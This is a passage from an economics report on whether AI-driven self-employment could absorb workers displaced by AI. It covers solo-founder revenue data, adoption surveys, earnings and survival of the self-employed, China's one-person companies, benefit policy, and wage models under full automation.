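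Most of that widening seems to have happened in 2025. If the top rose by 19 percent and the median fell by 23 percent that year, the ratio between them grew by about 55 percent, from about 39 in 2024. The timing fits the arrival of AI tools that can build most of a product, but it would also fit a sudden change in the kind of people who use Stripe Atlas.

When AI makes it easier to start a business, median revenue can fall even if no existing business earns less. Suppose five founders have revenues of $500, $800, $1,000, $3,000 and $40,000, so the median is $1,000. Two more people then use AI to start companies, with revenues of $100 and $300. The median falls to $800, although the original five are selling as much as before.

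Newcomers with low revenue can't explain the rise at the top, though. If 100 founders become 150 and all the newcomers earn little, the top tenth grows from 10 people to 15 by adding five who previously fell just short, so revenue in the top tenth should fall. Since it rose, either the best founders increased their sales or more very capable people started companies alone.

Competition may also have reduced typical revenue. Founders who ask similar AI systems for ideas tend to get similar answers. Lu and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and Gao of 291,314 Product Hunt launches, which found that the share of distinctive products fell from 25 to 16 percent after ChatGPT's release. If ten people launch nearly identical invoicing apps, they have to split the same customers, and their low costs let them undercut one another's prices.

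A low typical return doesn't necessarily mean founders are making a mistake. Suppose a product has a one in 20 chance of earning $100,000 and otherwise earns nothing, so it earns $5,000 on average. It isn't worth building for $10,000, but it is if AI cuts the cost to $2,000. More people will then try, and 19 out of 20 will lose their $2,000. The many solo launches on Product Hunt that had no further release within a year fit this pattern. Someone with savings or a salary can afford several attempts, but someone who has just lost a job and needs to pay rent may not be able to afford one.

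Carey also compared solo founders in the top tenth with those in the middle, using companies formed in 2022 and 2023. The top founders were about twice as likely to sell a product that depends on AI. They were also more likely to sell to businesses, and the median founder selling to businesses had more than four times the revenue of the median founder selling to consumers. Nearly 30 percent of the top founders' customers came back the following month, compared with 8 percent for founders in the middle. These comparisons are weak evidence about what causes success, because keeping customers is a large part of success itself. After two years, the top tenth of startups with several founders had 53 percent more revenue than the top tenth of solo startups.

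Stripe's figures are limited evidence about self-employment. Like its other figures on solo businesses, they measure revenue instead of income and can include founders who have employees. They also leave out payments made outside Stripe, such as bank transfers. Carey gives ratios instead of dollar amounts, so the median founder might have taken in $500 or $5,000. Most people who use Stripe Atlas want to build startups, so few are plumbers or local bookkeepers. The average earnings of all self-employed people, which the next section covers, are a better guide to what an ordinary owner can expect.

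### Base44, a one-person success

Base44 is among the best-known examples of what one founder can do with AI. Maor Shlomo, an Israeli programmer, launched it in early 2025 without outside investors. Customers describe an app in ordinary language, and Base44 writes the code and sets up the database and user accounts. Shlomo used AI coding tools to build Base44 itself, and he found many of its early users by posting about his progress online. Within six months it had about 250,000 users. In May 2025 it made a $189,000 profit after paying for the AI models it runs on.

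In June 2025 the website-building company Wix bought Base44 for about $80 million, plus later payments that depend on its performance. The initial $80 million equals about 35 years of Base44's profit at May's rate, so Wix was mostly paying for expected growth.

Base44 was a one-person business only briefly. When it was sold, at about six months old, it had eight employees, who shared roughly $25 million of the price as retention bonuses. News reports called it a solo company because Shlomo was still the only owner. AI let him start without a team, but he hired one once the business grew, and then sold it to a company with thousands of employees.

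He also had advantages that most people leaving a job don't. He had cofounded Explorium, a data company that raised more than $100 million, so he already knew how to build software and run a company. As in Kenya, the person who gained so much from AI was good at business before he used it.

### How many solo businesses use AI?

Only 8.4 percent of American businesses without employees used generative AI in 2025, according to the Association for Enterprise Opportunity's *The Main Street AI Paradox*, which analyzed a nationally representative survey of business owners. If that rate applied to all 30.4 million such businesses, about 2.6 million would have been using it. Among businesses with one to nine employees, the share using generative AI doubled in a year to 20 percent.

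Other sources give much higher figures. America's SBDC, a network of advice centers for small businesses, summarizes a Federal Reserve survey of firms with up to 499 employees. Chase (2026) counted how many of its small-business customers paid for AI tools with a Chase business credit card, so its count leaves out those who use only free chatbots.

| Group | What counts | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
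| Solo owners | Using generative AI | 8.4% | 2025 | Association for Enterprise Opportunity |
| Firms with 1 to 9 employees | Using generative AI | 20% | 2025 | Association for Enterprise Opportunity |
| Firms with 1 to 499 employees | Using any AI | 46% | Fall 2025 | America's SBDC |
| Chase small-business customers | Paying for AI by business card | About 16% | July 2026 | Chase |
| New owners | Using AI to help start the business | 60% | 2025 | Gusto |

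The Federal Reserve figure is high partly because larger firms use AI more and partly because the survey counts AI features in software a business already uses. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Chartbook on Nonemployer Firms* (2026), which covers the 5,027 businesses without employees in the same survey, gives this definition. The survey also isn't a random sample, so its respondents may use more technology than other owners.

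Gusto's figure concerns a different group, new owners, who may be much more likely to use AI than people who have run the same one-person business for 20 years. If so, AI could change who starts a business while having little effect on most existing ones. Use has probably also grown since 2025. The share of Chase customers paying for AI was below 1 percent at the start of 2023.

About 32 percent of owners who work alone said AI was irrelevant to their business, compared with 21 percent of owners with employees. That may well be true for a dog walker with a full schedule. Solo owners didn't report more technical difficulty than owners with employees. Among businesses with a website or social media page, 19.3 percent used AI, compared with 2.8 percent of those without one. AI users also reported more trouble finding customers and raising money than non-users did, which suggests that some turned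 to AI because they were struggling.

Among solo owners who used AI, 92 percent said it had helped their business. They chose to use it, so their answers don't show what it would do for owners who didn't. Owners can also misjudge its effect. The café owner in the earlier example might credit AI with her busiest month, even though the discount it suggested had cut her profit by more than a quarter.

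Nearly a third of the businesses without employees in the Federal Reserve survey planned to hire within a year, although they were less likely to be profitable than firms that already had staff. AI could bring in the extra sales to pay for a first employee, but it could also do the work that employee would have done.

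## Could self-employment replace lost jobs, or would it hide unemployment?

If most solo owners never hire anyone, a typical new solo business can replace only one lost job. Self-employment would then have to grow enormously to make up for mass layoffs, and the new owners would need to earn a living from it.

### How many people could it absorb?

The American labor force had 170.7 million people in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so one percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people. Hipple and Hammond, two economists at the bureau, found that 14.3 percent of the unincorporated self-employed and 42.1 percent of the incorporated had paid employees in 2015. If those shares still hold, about 12.2 million of today's 16.5 million self-employed people work alone. *Self-Employment in California*, a fact sheet from the Public Policy Institute of California,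 uses newer data and reports that 24 percent of self-employed people outside California have a paid employee, which would put the number who work alone at about 12.5 million.

Using the lower estimate, a 20 percent rise in solo self-employment would be about 2.4 million people.

| Change | People |
|---|---|
| Growth in all self-employment, March 2019 to October 2026 | 1.2 million |
| One-point rise in the unemployment rate | 1.7 million |
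| 20 percent rise in solo self-employment | 2.4 million |
| Ten-point rise in the unemployment rate | 17.1 million |

A 20 percent rise in the number of people working alone could therefore more than make up for a one-point rise in unemployment, but only a seventh of a ten-point rise. To absorb all ten points, their number would have to grow from 12.2 million to 29.3 million. About a fifth of American workers, including owners with staff, would then work for themselves, roughly the same share as in the late 1940s.

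Self-employment might also grow too slowly to replace lost jobs. The 20 percent rise that Palagashvili found took about two and a half years. At that pace across the whole economy, solo self-employment would take about 12 years to reach 29.3 million. Amodei warned in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

And her figure covers only the ten occupations most exposed to AI. There is little sign of a similar rise elsewhere. FRED's *Employment Level* (2025), a data series on the St. Louis Fed's website, shows between 9.6 and 10.3 million unincorporated self-employed people in the second half of 2025. In October 2026 there were 9.4 million. These monthly figures are noisy, but they would be hard to reconcile with a national boom in self-employment.

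A new solo owner also does not always mean one fewer unemployed person. If an analyst quits to consult alone and her firm hires an unemployed person to replace her, unemployment falls by one. If the firm gives her work to AI instead, there is one more business but unemployment does not change. The comparison in the table favors self-employment because it assumes that every new owner would otherwise have been out of work.

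Owners who hire could absorb more people. PPIC found that 22 percent of self-employed Californians have paid employees, with a median of three. If a hundred new owners included 22 employers with three employees each, they would provide 66 jobs. But recent growth in business applications has come mostly from people who look unlikely to hire, and most owners don't plan to build a large company. Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley's *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (2011) found that few people about to start a business intended to bring a new idea to market or serve customers whom nobody else served. Most wanted to offer an existing service to an existing market, as lawyers, real estate agents, shopkeepers and builders usually do, and had little desire to grow. About half gave reasons other than money for starting a business, such as being their own boss or setting their own hours.

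Self-employment is a weaker replacement for lost jobs when new businesses take customers from existing ones. A laid-off accountant who offers tax returns to local shops will get many of her customers from other accountants. Unless lower prices bring in shops that previously had no accountant, some of what she earns will come at their expense.

### What the self-employed earn

For 25 years, the standard view was that self-employment usually pays less than a job. Hamilton (2000) found in *Does entrepreneurship pay?* that most American entrepreneurs started out earning less than they would have as employees, and that their earnings then grew more slowly. After ten years in business, the median gap was 35 percent, so someone who could have made $60,000 in a job would be making $39,000.

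Hamilton's data did not support the idea that self-employed people earn less because they are less able and couldn't get good jobs. The earnings gap was also similar across industries and under three different measures of earnings. It leaves out fringe benefits such as health insurance, so the real difference was probably larger. Hamilton concluded that many owners accept lower pay because they like working for themselves.

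Tax records have since shown something very different. *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship* (Bhandari, Kass and colleagues, 2026) used Internal Revenue Service data to compare business owners with similar wage earners over time. The owners had significantly higher average incomes and faster income growth. The study also found that nonfinancial motives played only a limited role in people's decisions to become owners.

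Much of this disagreement is probably about averages and medians. The Minneapolis Fed's *Tax data reveal rewards and risks of self-employment* explains that Bhandari and colleagues follow "the typical dollar earned in self-employment" rather than the typical entrepreneur. Suppose nine owners make $40,000 each and a tenth makes $500,000, while similar employees make $60,000. The owners average $86,000, but nine of the ten would earn more as employees. The tenth owner earns 58 percent of the total, so the typical dollar belongs to that owner.

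The other nine matter more for deciding whether mass self-employment could support a country's workers. Bhandari and colleagues do show that business ownership can pay very well and that surveys may miss much of the income. But their data include partners in law firms and owners with many employees, who have little in common with a laid-off copywriter looking for clients.

California's figures separate these groups somewhat better. Median earnings in 2024 for men were:

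| Men in California | Median earnings, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Owners of incorporated businesses | $85,500 |
| Wage and salary workers | $76,000 |
| Independent contractors and owners of unincorporated businesses | $49,900 |

The unincorporated group earned 34 percent less than employees, almost the same gap that Hamilton found a generation ago. Women's earnings followed the same pattern with smaller gaps. Shorter hours explain part of the difference, since only half of the independent contractors worked full time all year, compared with 68 percent of the incorporated owners. Some contractors want short hours, but others would work more if they had more customers.

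Telling people to incorporate so that they can earn $85,500 would also be a mistake, since owners usually incorporate because they already have a business worth protecting. In Hipple and Hammond's data, 42 percent of incorporated owners had employees. A person who starts alone after a layoff will more often resemble the contractors, at least for the first few years.

### How long self-employment lasts

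Many people don't stay self-employed for long. Goetz and colleagues used linked tax and wage records to track people from one year to the next. Of every 100 people whose only earnings in 2018 came from self-employment, about 73 were in the same position in 2019, around 10 had some wage income, and 16 or 17 had no paid work. Of every 100 people with a wage in 2018, 90 still had one in 2019.

Some of the people who stopped working had retired, because the self-employed are older on average than employees. The businesses were even less stable. More than a third of sole proprietors operating in 2018 had closed or become inactive by 2019. The share was about a quarter among those with a federal tax number for their business, and one in eight among partnerships. Many closures were harmless, as when a teacher stops driving for a ride-hailing app on Saturdays. Businesses were more likely to close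 if their owners also earned a wage.

These owners could fall back on wage work because 2019 was a good year to look for a job. AI could make that much harder. It could also take away the wages that many owners earn alongside their businesses. A designer who keeps a salaried job can survive three months without a client, but if she loses the salary, those months may use up her savings.

The Federal Reserve Banks surveyed small businesses and found that, among those that had financial trouble, 64 percent of businesses without employees used the owner's personal funds to deal with it, compared with 54 percent of businesses with employees. In many one-person businesses, then, the owner's household bears the financial risk.

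People in jobs exposed to AI were more likely than others to enter solo self-employment and also more likely to return to ordinary employment, according to research described by eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes digital trade in developing countries. That could mean AI makes it easier to try working alone. It could also mean that many people try it while they look for a job.

### Starting a business because there is no job

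Economists call it necessity self-employment when people work for themselves because they can't find an acceptable job. They usually contrast it with opportunity entrepreneurship, in which someone starts a business because it looks better than the alternatives. The distinction is hard to measure because most people have several reasons for working for themselves and may describe them differently after a good year.

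Robert Fairlie and Frank Fossen proposed classifying people who were unemployed just before starting a business as necessity entrepreneurs, and everyone else who starts one as opportunity entrepreneurs. In American data, necessity entrepreneurship rises in recessions and opportunity entrepreneurship falls. Opportunity entrepreneurs also tend to start businesses with more potential to grow.

The mix changed quickly during the pandemic. The Kauffman Foundation, which studies entrepreneurship and uses a similar definition, estimates that the share of new American entrepreneurs who had been unemployed rose from about 13 percent in 2019 to about 30 percent in 2020.

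The test can misclassify people in both directions. An engineer who had planned a company for years and started it a week after a layoff would count as a necessity entrepreneur. An illustrator who quits because her employer has stopped giving her work would count as an opportunity entrepreneur. If AI mainly reduces hiring, the second error becomes more common, because people may leave shrinking departments before they are laid off.

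Losing a job pushes some people into business. Knut Røed and Jens Fredrik Skogstrøm studied Norwegian workers whose employers went bankrupt and found that losing a job this way more than doubled the chance of becoming an entrepreneur. But few employees start a business in any given period, so even at double the usual rate, only a small share of people who lose their jobs would do so. Most look for another job, because a job pays from the first month, while a business may cost money for a year before it pays anything.

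People who start a business under pressure don't necessarily run bad ones. In *Forced Entrepreneurs*, Isaac Hacamo and Kristoph Kleiner studied the employment histories of about 640,000 Americans and found that people who graduated from college when unemployment was high were more likely to become entrepreneurs. These founders' companies were also more likely to survive, innovate and attract venture capital than those of people who chose freely to start one.

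Hacamo and Kleiner attribute this to the kind of people who were pushed into starting companies. Bad job markets especially affected people who would otherwise have had high-paying jobs, and these people started more successful companies. In a good year, a bank or consulting firm would have hired them instead.

This is the best evidence for optimism about graduates who can't get entry-level office jobs because of AI. Some of them may be people whom good salaries would once have kept from starting businesses. But I would not apply this result to laid-off workers in general.

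A 55-year-old insurance clerk with a mortgage has different skills, savings and contacts from a graduate who narrowly missed out on a bank job. Venture capital also funds only a tiny share of new businesses.

### Disguised unemployment in Indian villages

None of this survey evidence shows whether a self-employed person would rather have a job. Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani addressed this problem with an experiment in 60 villages in Odisha, India, reported in *Labor Rationing* (2021). Many men there do casual farm work by the day when they can get it, and run tiny businesses or work their own land when they can't.

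In randomly chosen villages, the researchers arranged month-long jobs outside the village for about 24 percent of the local labor force. If the remaining workers had already had as much wage work as they wanted, farmers would have had to raise pay to replace the missing men, or do without them.

That is what happened in the busy months of the farming year, when wages rose at once and local employment fell. In the slow months, wages and total employment didn't change. The men who stayed behind took over the work of those who had left, at the same pay, so they must have wanted those jobs already. Breza and colleagues estimate that there were no jobs for more than a quarter of the labor supply in the slow months, and that at least 24 percent of self-employment among casual workers occurred only because they couldn't find jobs.

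Suppose that in one village farmers hire 30 men a day, another 40 men work for themselves and 30 are idle. Outside jobs then take away 24 men, including eight of the farmers' usual workers. The farmers fill the eight places the next morning without raising wages, and five of the replacements close their vegetable stalls to take the work. Those five had been self-employed only because they couldn't find a job, but a survey taken the day before would have counted them as employed.

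The result doesn't transfer directly to the United States, where wage jobs are far more common and unemployed people can often claim benefits. In a July 2023 supplement to the household survey, about 80 percent of American independent contractors said they preferred their arrangement to a traditional job, and fewer than one in ten said they would prefer a traditional job. Disguised unemployment in this group therefore seems fairly small now. But the villages show that it depends heavily on demand for labor, since the same men went from having enough wage work to having far too little within a few months.

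### A jobless economy with a low unemployment rate

American statistics would measure a similar change poorly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Class of worker* (2025) counts people as self-employed even if their businesses make no profit or lose money. A laid-off copywriter who spends the week pitching to clients for her new business, pays for a website and earns nothing can therefore count as employed.

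If AI eliminated 17.1 million American jobs and everyone affected looked for another, the unemployment rate would rise by ten percentage points. But the official figures would depend heavily on what those people did next.

| What the 17.1 million people do | Unemployment rate | Self-employed share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| All look for jobs | 14.1% | 11% |
| Half look for jobs, half start businesses | 9.1% | 16% |
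| All start businesses | 4.1% | 21% |

In the last row, the unemployment rate is the same as it was in October 2026. This would seem to show that AI had brought mass self-employment rather than mass unemployment, even if most of the new business owners had hardly any customers.

Their incomes would give a better idea of what had happened. Nonemployer businesses averaged about $59,000 in receipts in 2023. If 17.1 million more people started one and total receipts stayed the same, the average would fall to about $38,000 before expenses. If receipts grew in proportion to the number of businesses, the average would hold steady, and the optimists would have a good case. The Census Bureau publishes these figures only after a long delay.

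Figures on hours would help less, because they would miss someone who works 50 hours a week for very little, such as a driver who waits all day for fares. This kind of underemployment is common in poor countries, because few people can afford to go without work while they look for something better.

### China's one-person companies

China is trying to encourage this kind of self-employment. In the summer of 2026, its cabinet approved an "employment-first" plan for the second half of the decade. Zhao links the plan to one-person companies because it promises to support flexible work, new forms of employment and large-scale skills training. He sees policy shifting from supplying jobs to helping workers adapt.

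Cities have gone further than the national plan. Several, including Suzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen, have courted people who want to run a company alone using AI, offering benefits such as free or cheap office space and subsidized computing power. Some have set up whole buildings where these founders work near one another and can find partners and customers.

Chinese officials have reason to be interested in one-person companies, which graduates can start without finding an employer. Unemployment among city dwellers aged 16 to 24, not counting students, reached 18.9 percent in August 2025, and more than 12 million people graduate from the country's colleges each year. One-person companies also improve the figures Chinese universities report on how many graduates have found something to do, because those figures include people who start businesses or freelance. A university could therefore count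 a graduate who registers a company, at least at first, even if the company never makes a sale.

Registrations are weak evidence of whether the policy works. In Chinese company law, a "one-person company" has traditionally meant a limited company with a single shareholder. It can have 500 employees, and its owner can be another company. Metteo's total of just over 16 million is probably a count of this legal type. Pringle reports that investors mentioned a figure of 30 million to Gross, which is even less certain.

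A change in the law also makes recent growth hard to interpret. Until July 2024, a person could set up only one such company. The revised law removed that limit, so a shopkeeper with three stores can now set up a separate company for each. Registrations could rise for that reason even if nobody used AI. To judge the policy, one would need to know how many founders still have customers after the subsidies end, and what they earn.

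To show how hard it is to find customers, Zhao cites an analysis of 431 failed startups by the research firm CB Insights. Of these, 70 percent had run out of money and 43 percent had made something the market didn't need. He expects one-person companies to do worse. A free desk and cheap computing power reduce a founder's costs, but they don't help much if nobody wants the product. Graduates are also an odd group to rely on, because they have had little time to build the experience and contacts that help people who work alone.

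### Insurance and benefits for people who work alone

Governments can make self-employment less risky. In the early 2000s, France changed its unemployment insurance so that unemployed people who started a business could keep receiving benefits while the business earned little, and could return to the benefit system if it failed.

Johan Hombert, Antoinette Schoar, David Sraer and David Thesmar studied the reform in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (2020). It led to significantly more new firms. These started smaller than earlier ones but survived at similar rates and grew about as fast, which is evidence against the concern that such a policy attracts people with poor ideas who wouldn't have risked their own money.

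The French reform added few jobs overall, because employment at existing firms fell by almost as much as the new firms added. The new firms were more productive than the old ones, so the economy still gained, but the result suggests that new businesses may not make up for mass layoffs. The reform did not involve AI, and new firms might take less business from existing ones if AI let them offer things nobody sold before. However, most of the owners Hurst and Pugsley studied had no plans to offer anything new.

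American founders have less protection. The self-employed generally can't claim unemployment benefits when work dries up. Congress created a program to cover them during the pandemic, but it ended in September 2021. A few states let some unemployed people receive payments while they start a business, for no longer than ordinary benefits would have lasted.

Workers who leave a job also lose its benefits. Private American employers spend about 30 percent of compensation on benefits, including paid leave, insurance, retirement contributions and payroll taxes. At that ratio, an employee with a $45,000 wage costs the employer about $19,000 more in benefits. A contractor who earns $45,000 has to pay for all of this herself or go without, though since the Affordable Care Act she can at least buy health insurance on an exchange.

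Palagashvili points out that a shift from payrolls to independent work could move many people out of employer-sponsored benefits without changing total employment. She favors portable benefits, which workers own and keep when they change clients. By July 2026, ten states had passed laws to encourage portable benefits, including New Hampshire and Louisiana, which both did so that year.

The state laws address a legal risk for companies that pay into a contractor's retirement or health account. A court could treat the payment as a reason to decide that the contractor is really an employee, which would make the company liable for much more. Under these laws, a contribution to an account that the worker owns does not by itself make the worker an employee. Palagashvili wants Congress to pass a similar rule for federal law.

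These laws allow companies to contribute but don't require them to. If a delivery company put in 4 percent of a driver's $45,000 earnings, she would get $1,800 a year, less than a tenth of what the average employer would spend on benefits. A consultant with 20 small clients might get nothing, because each client has little reason to set up a contribution for someone who works one day a month. Labor unions also worry that companies will use small contributions to defend treating people as contractors when they ought to be employees.

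Portable accounts also do little about the main risk in a jobless economy, which is having no customers, because contributions stop when the work stops. Insurance against lost income would help more, but it is hard to run for the self-employed. An unemployment office can ask an employer whether it laid someone off. If a self-employed designer's client list shrinks by half, the office can't easily tell whether she lost the clients or chose to work less. France's reform avoided part of this problem because the people starting businesses had already earned their benefits in earlier jobs, but a graduate who has never had a job would not qualify for such benefits.

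## What happens to self-employment if AI can do almost all work?

A graduate with no savings and no clients has only her labor to sell, and its value depends heavily on whether AI can do nearly all useful work or all of it. If a few tasks still need a person, those tasks can become more valuable. Under full automation, where machines can do every economically important task at least as well as people, most of what a solo owner now earns could disappear.

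### When AI does most of a job

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring theory of production, in which one bad part can ruin the whole product. He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a single job. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, and the quality of each task depends on the hours she gives it. The value of her output is these qualities multiplied together, so excellent research is worth little if she presents it so badly that the client ignores it.

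Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the algebra. A worker has *h* hours and *n* tasks, and each hour adds *a* to a task's quality. If AI does *k* of the tasks at quality *θ*, then

output = *θ*^*k* × (*a* × *h* ÷ (*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*).

Suppose a solo consultant spends 40 hours a week on four tasks: finding clients, research, analysis and presentations. Ten hours on a task gives it a quality of 1, so her output without AI is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1, or 1. The table shows her output with AI of different qualities.

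| Tasks AI does | Her hours on each other task | AI quality 0.6 | AI quality 1 | AI quality 3 | AI quality 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.4 | 4 | 36 | 100 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.9 | 4 | 108 | 500 |
| 4 | None | 0.1 | 1 | 81 | 625 |

If AI does two of a worker's four tasks exactly as well as she did, her output quadruples, because she can spend twice as long on each of the other two. AI is worth using for one or two tasks even if it does them worse than she did.

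The last two rows show why a rising income would not mean that her work was safe. At quality 3, AI produces 81 alone and 108 with her help, so she adds 27. At quality 5, it does better without her. The change comes at quality 4, the best she can manage by spending all 40 hours on one task. Her contribution grows as AI improves, peaks at quality 3 and then falls quickly to nothing. Gans similarly warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible option.

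The example ignores what AI costs and assumes, unlike the earlier bookkeeping example, that clients will pay for all the extra output.

Self-employed people who sell one narrow service are at more risk than those whose work combines many tasks. Imas compares a company that could automate the last remaining task in a job with one that could automate one task out of 20. Only the first company saves a whole salary, so it has more reason to spend $10 million on the technology. Long-haul trucking consists mostly of driving, while management consulting combines at least seven or eight tasks. A single invention therefore threatens a self-employed trucker more than a consultant, even though AI can already help with more of the consultant's work.

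AI may also take over tasks that people do better. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps, several of which AI can complete in a row. If using a person for the middle step of three would improve the result by $5, but passing the work to that person and back costs $8, it is cheaper to have AI do all three. The same cost can keep a task with a person who does most of the steps around it. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* quotes a manager who thought that splitting off routine tasks would require too much switching between AI and staff.

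### Wages on the way to full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens as AI approaches artificial general intelligence, defined as the ability to perform every task people can. The model divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines can do harder tasks. People can still do those tasks too, and only people can do the rest. The economy needs every task, so a shortage of any one holds back output.

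Automation raises wages at first, because machines do more of the work and people concentrate on what machines can't do. Eventually there are too many people for the remaining tasks, and some have to do work that machines can also do. Everyone's wage then falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

Wages can collapse to that level before AI can do every task. With ten units of capital (machines, buildings and computers) for every unit of labor, they reach it once machines can do 91 percent (ten-elevenths) of tasks. In one of the paper's examples, total wages rise until machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks and then drop by about 85 percent.

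Investment has the opposite effect to automation, because more capital makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and investment, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain | Rise along with output, by about 2 percent a year |
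| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

All four scenarios start from the same economy and differ only in how hard the hardest human tasks are and how quickly machines become able to do them. The periods of 5 and 20 years come from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so the model does not predict when any of this will happen. Its equations imply that wages would end up about 64 percent below their starting level in both AGI scenarios, while output grew by 18 percent a year.

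### Why pay would depend on the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that AI can do all useful work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy or science. Other work, perhaps including crafts, hospitality and design, is supplementary. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, because growth would stop if any of it depended on a fixed number of humans. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

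Suppose AI can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work with computing power that rents for $8. No client will pay her more than $8 an hour. If she charges less, clients will hire her instead of the AI, and demand will push her rate up to about $8. If the economy then grows a hundredfold and the computing power still rents for $8, she will still earn about $8 an hour.

People whose work hasn't been automated also earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise someone would automate their work. A potter, for example, might keep her trade only because she earns too little to make replacing her worthwhile.

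In Restrepo's model, wages therefore never reach zero, but labor's share of national income does. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21, and that this total could one day reach 10^54. Today's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so computing is still scarce, although AI may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same work. If computers reached 10^54 operations a second, the brains of eight billion people would perform less than a trillionth of a trillionth as many.

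If automation were limited mainly by computing power, wages in Restrepo's model would change gradually. Total pay would keep rising, although people with a particular skill would earn less for a while whenever AI was taking over some of their tasks. If computing were plentiful and the limit were knowing how to automate each task, pay could jump up or down. It would drop suddenly for people whose last remaining task AI learned to do, while people whose tasks AI couldn't yet do might earn very high incomes until the next breakthrough. If AI learned to do a self-employed translator's last remaining task, she would have no employer to move her to another one.

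Restrepo also finds that total wages would be higher than before AI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in an efficient economy they must be producing at least as much with it. This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh, but Restrepo is comparing full automation with an economy that has no computing power at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, full automation returns wages to the level they would have without any automation. Wages today are well above that level because machines already do much of the work and make the rest more valuable.

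Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, that moving from today's partial automation to full automation may not benefit workers. Restrepo concedes that his argument weakens if people in the zone without AI have to compete with AI for land and energy. But Korinek and Suh find that wages can start growing again after a collapse if AI also automates scientific progress.

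### A job, but perhaps not a living

Even if AI is better than people at everything, people may still have work because of comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in the work they give up the least to do. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith imagines a unit of computing power that could provide either $1,000 of medical care or $2,000 of electrical engineering in an hour. A human doctor provides only $200 of care in the same time, but she keeps her job because using the AI for medical care would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of care.

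How much she can charge depends on the price of computing. AI needs a fifth of a unit of computing to provide the $200 worth of care she provides in an hour. As long as the unit is worth $2,000 to engineers, that fifth costs $400, so she is cheaper at any rate up to $200 an hour. If companies build so many chips that the next unit is worth only $50 in its best remaining use, replacing her costs $10 an hour, and she can't charge more than that. She may still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but $10 an hour isn't enough for her to live on.

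Smith replies that this won't happen, because a richer society will keep finding valuable things to do with more computing power. In Restrepo's main model, the price of computing settles at a fixed level instead of rising with the economy. They disagree about how valuable the next use of computing will be once there is a huge amount of it. Restrepo adds that comparative advantage doesn't require AI to leave any job entirely to people. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country can make both goods and set their prices.

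Smith also says good jobs are possible but not guaranteed. His argument depends on something limiting AI but not people, such as a shortage of chips. People and data centers both need energy and land, so AI's owners could bid up their prices until people couldn't afford food. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but that did not save them when cars made better use of scarce city land. Smith favors laws that would stop data centers from taking too much land and energy.

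Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks land and energy will eventually push wages below what people need to survive. To illustrate, suppose landowners receive a tenth of all income, and the number of workers (human and AI) and the amount of other capital grow a hundredfold. In the standard production function he uses, wages fall by 37 percent and rents rise 63-fold. If technology also raised productivity by 58 percent, wages would return to their original level, but workers would face even higher rents.

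Before AI, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve and the resulting labor shortage would push wages back up. AI removes that floor because it can keep working for just the cost of its electricity. Barnett estimates about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years. He notes that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

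### What a solo owner earns besides a wage

A solo owner's profit combines pay for her labor with a return on what she owns. The pay for her labor is what she would earn doing the same work for someone else, and anything above that comes from her savings, equipment, land, license or reputation. These three invented owners would fare very differently if AI cut the value of their labor by 90 percent and nothing else changed.

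| Owner | Pay for labor | Return on what she owns | Income now | Income afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriter with a laptop and a few regular clients | $57,000 | $3,000 | $60,000 | $8,700 |
| Tax adviser with a license and a good name | $70,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $37,000 |
| Guesthouse owner with no mortgage | $30,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 | $53,000 |

Owning an AI-run service would not help the copywriter much if anyone else could set up the same one. Suppose 1,000 shops in a city each pay $200 a month for bookkeeping done entirely by AI. Each owner of a bookkeeping service spends $10 a month per shop on computing, plus a total of $500 a month on software and insurance. The high profits attract newcomers, who cut prices to win customers.

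| Owners | Shops per owner | Monthly price | Monthly profit per owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | $200 | $18,500 |
| 20 | 50 | $100 | $4,000 |
| 40 | 25 | $40 | $250 |
| 50 | 20 | $35 | $0 |

People stop entering a market when they could earn more elsewhere. If they can easily get jobs that pay $4,000 a month, the number of owners will settle at around 20. If those jobs have disappeared, people will keep entering until each owner makes $250 a month or less. Mass unemployment would therefore reduce the income of people who already run their own businesses.

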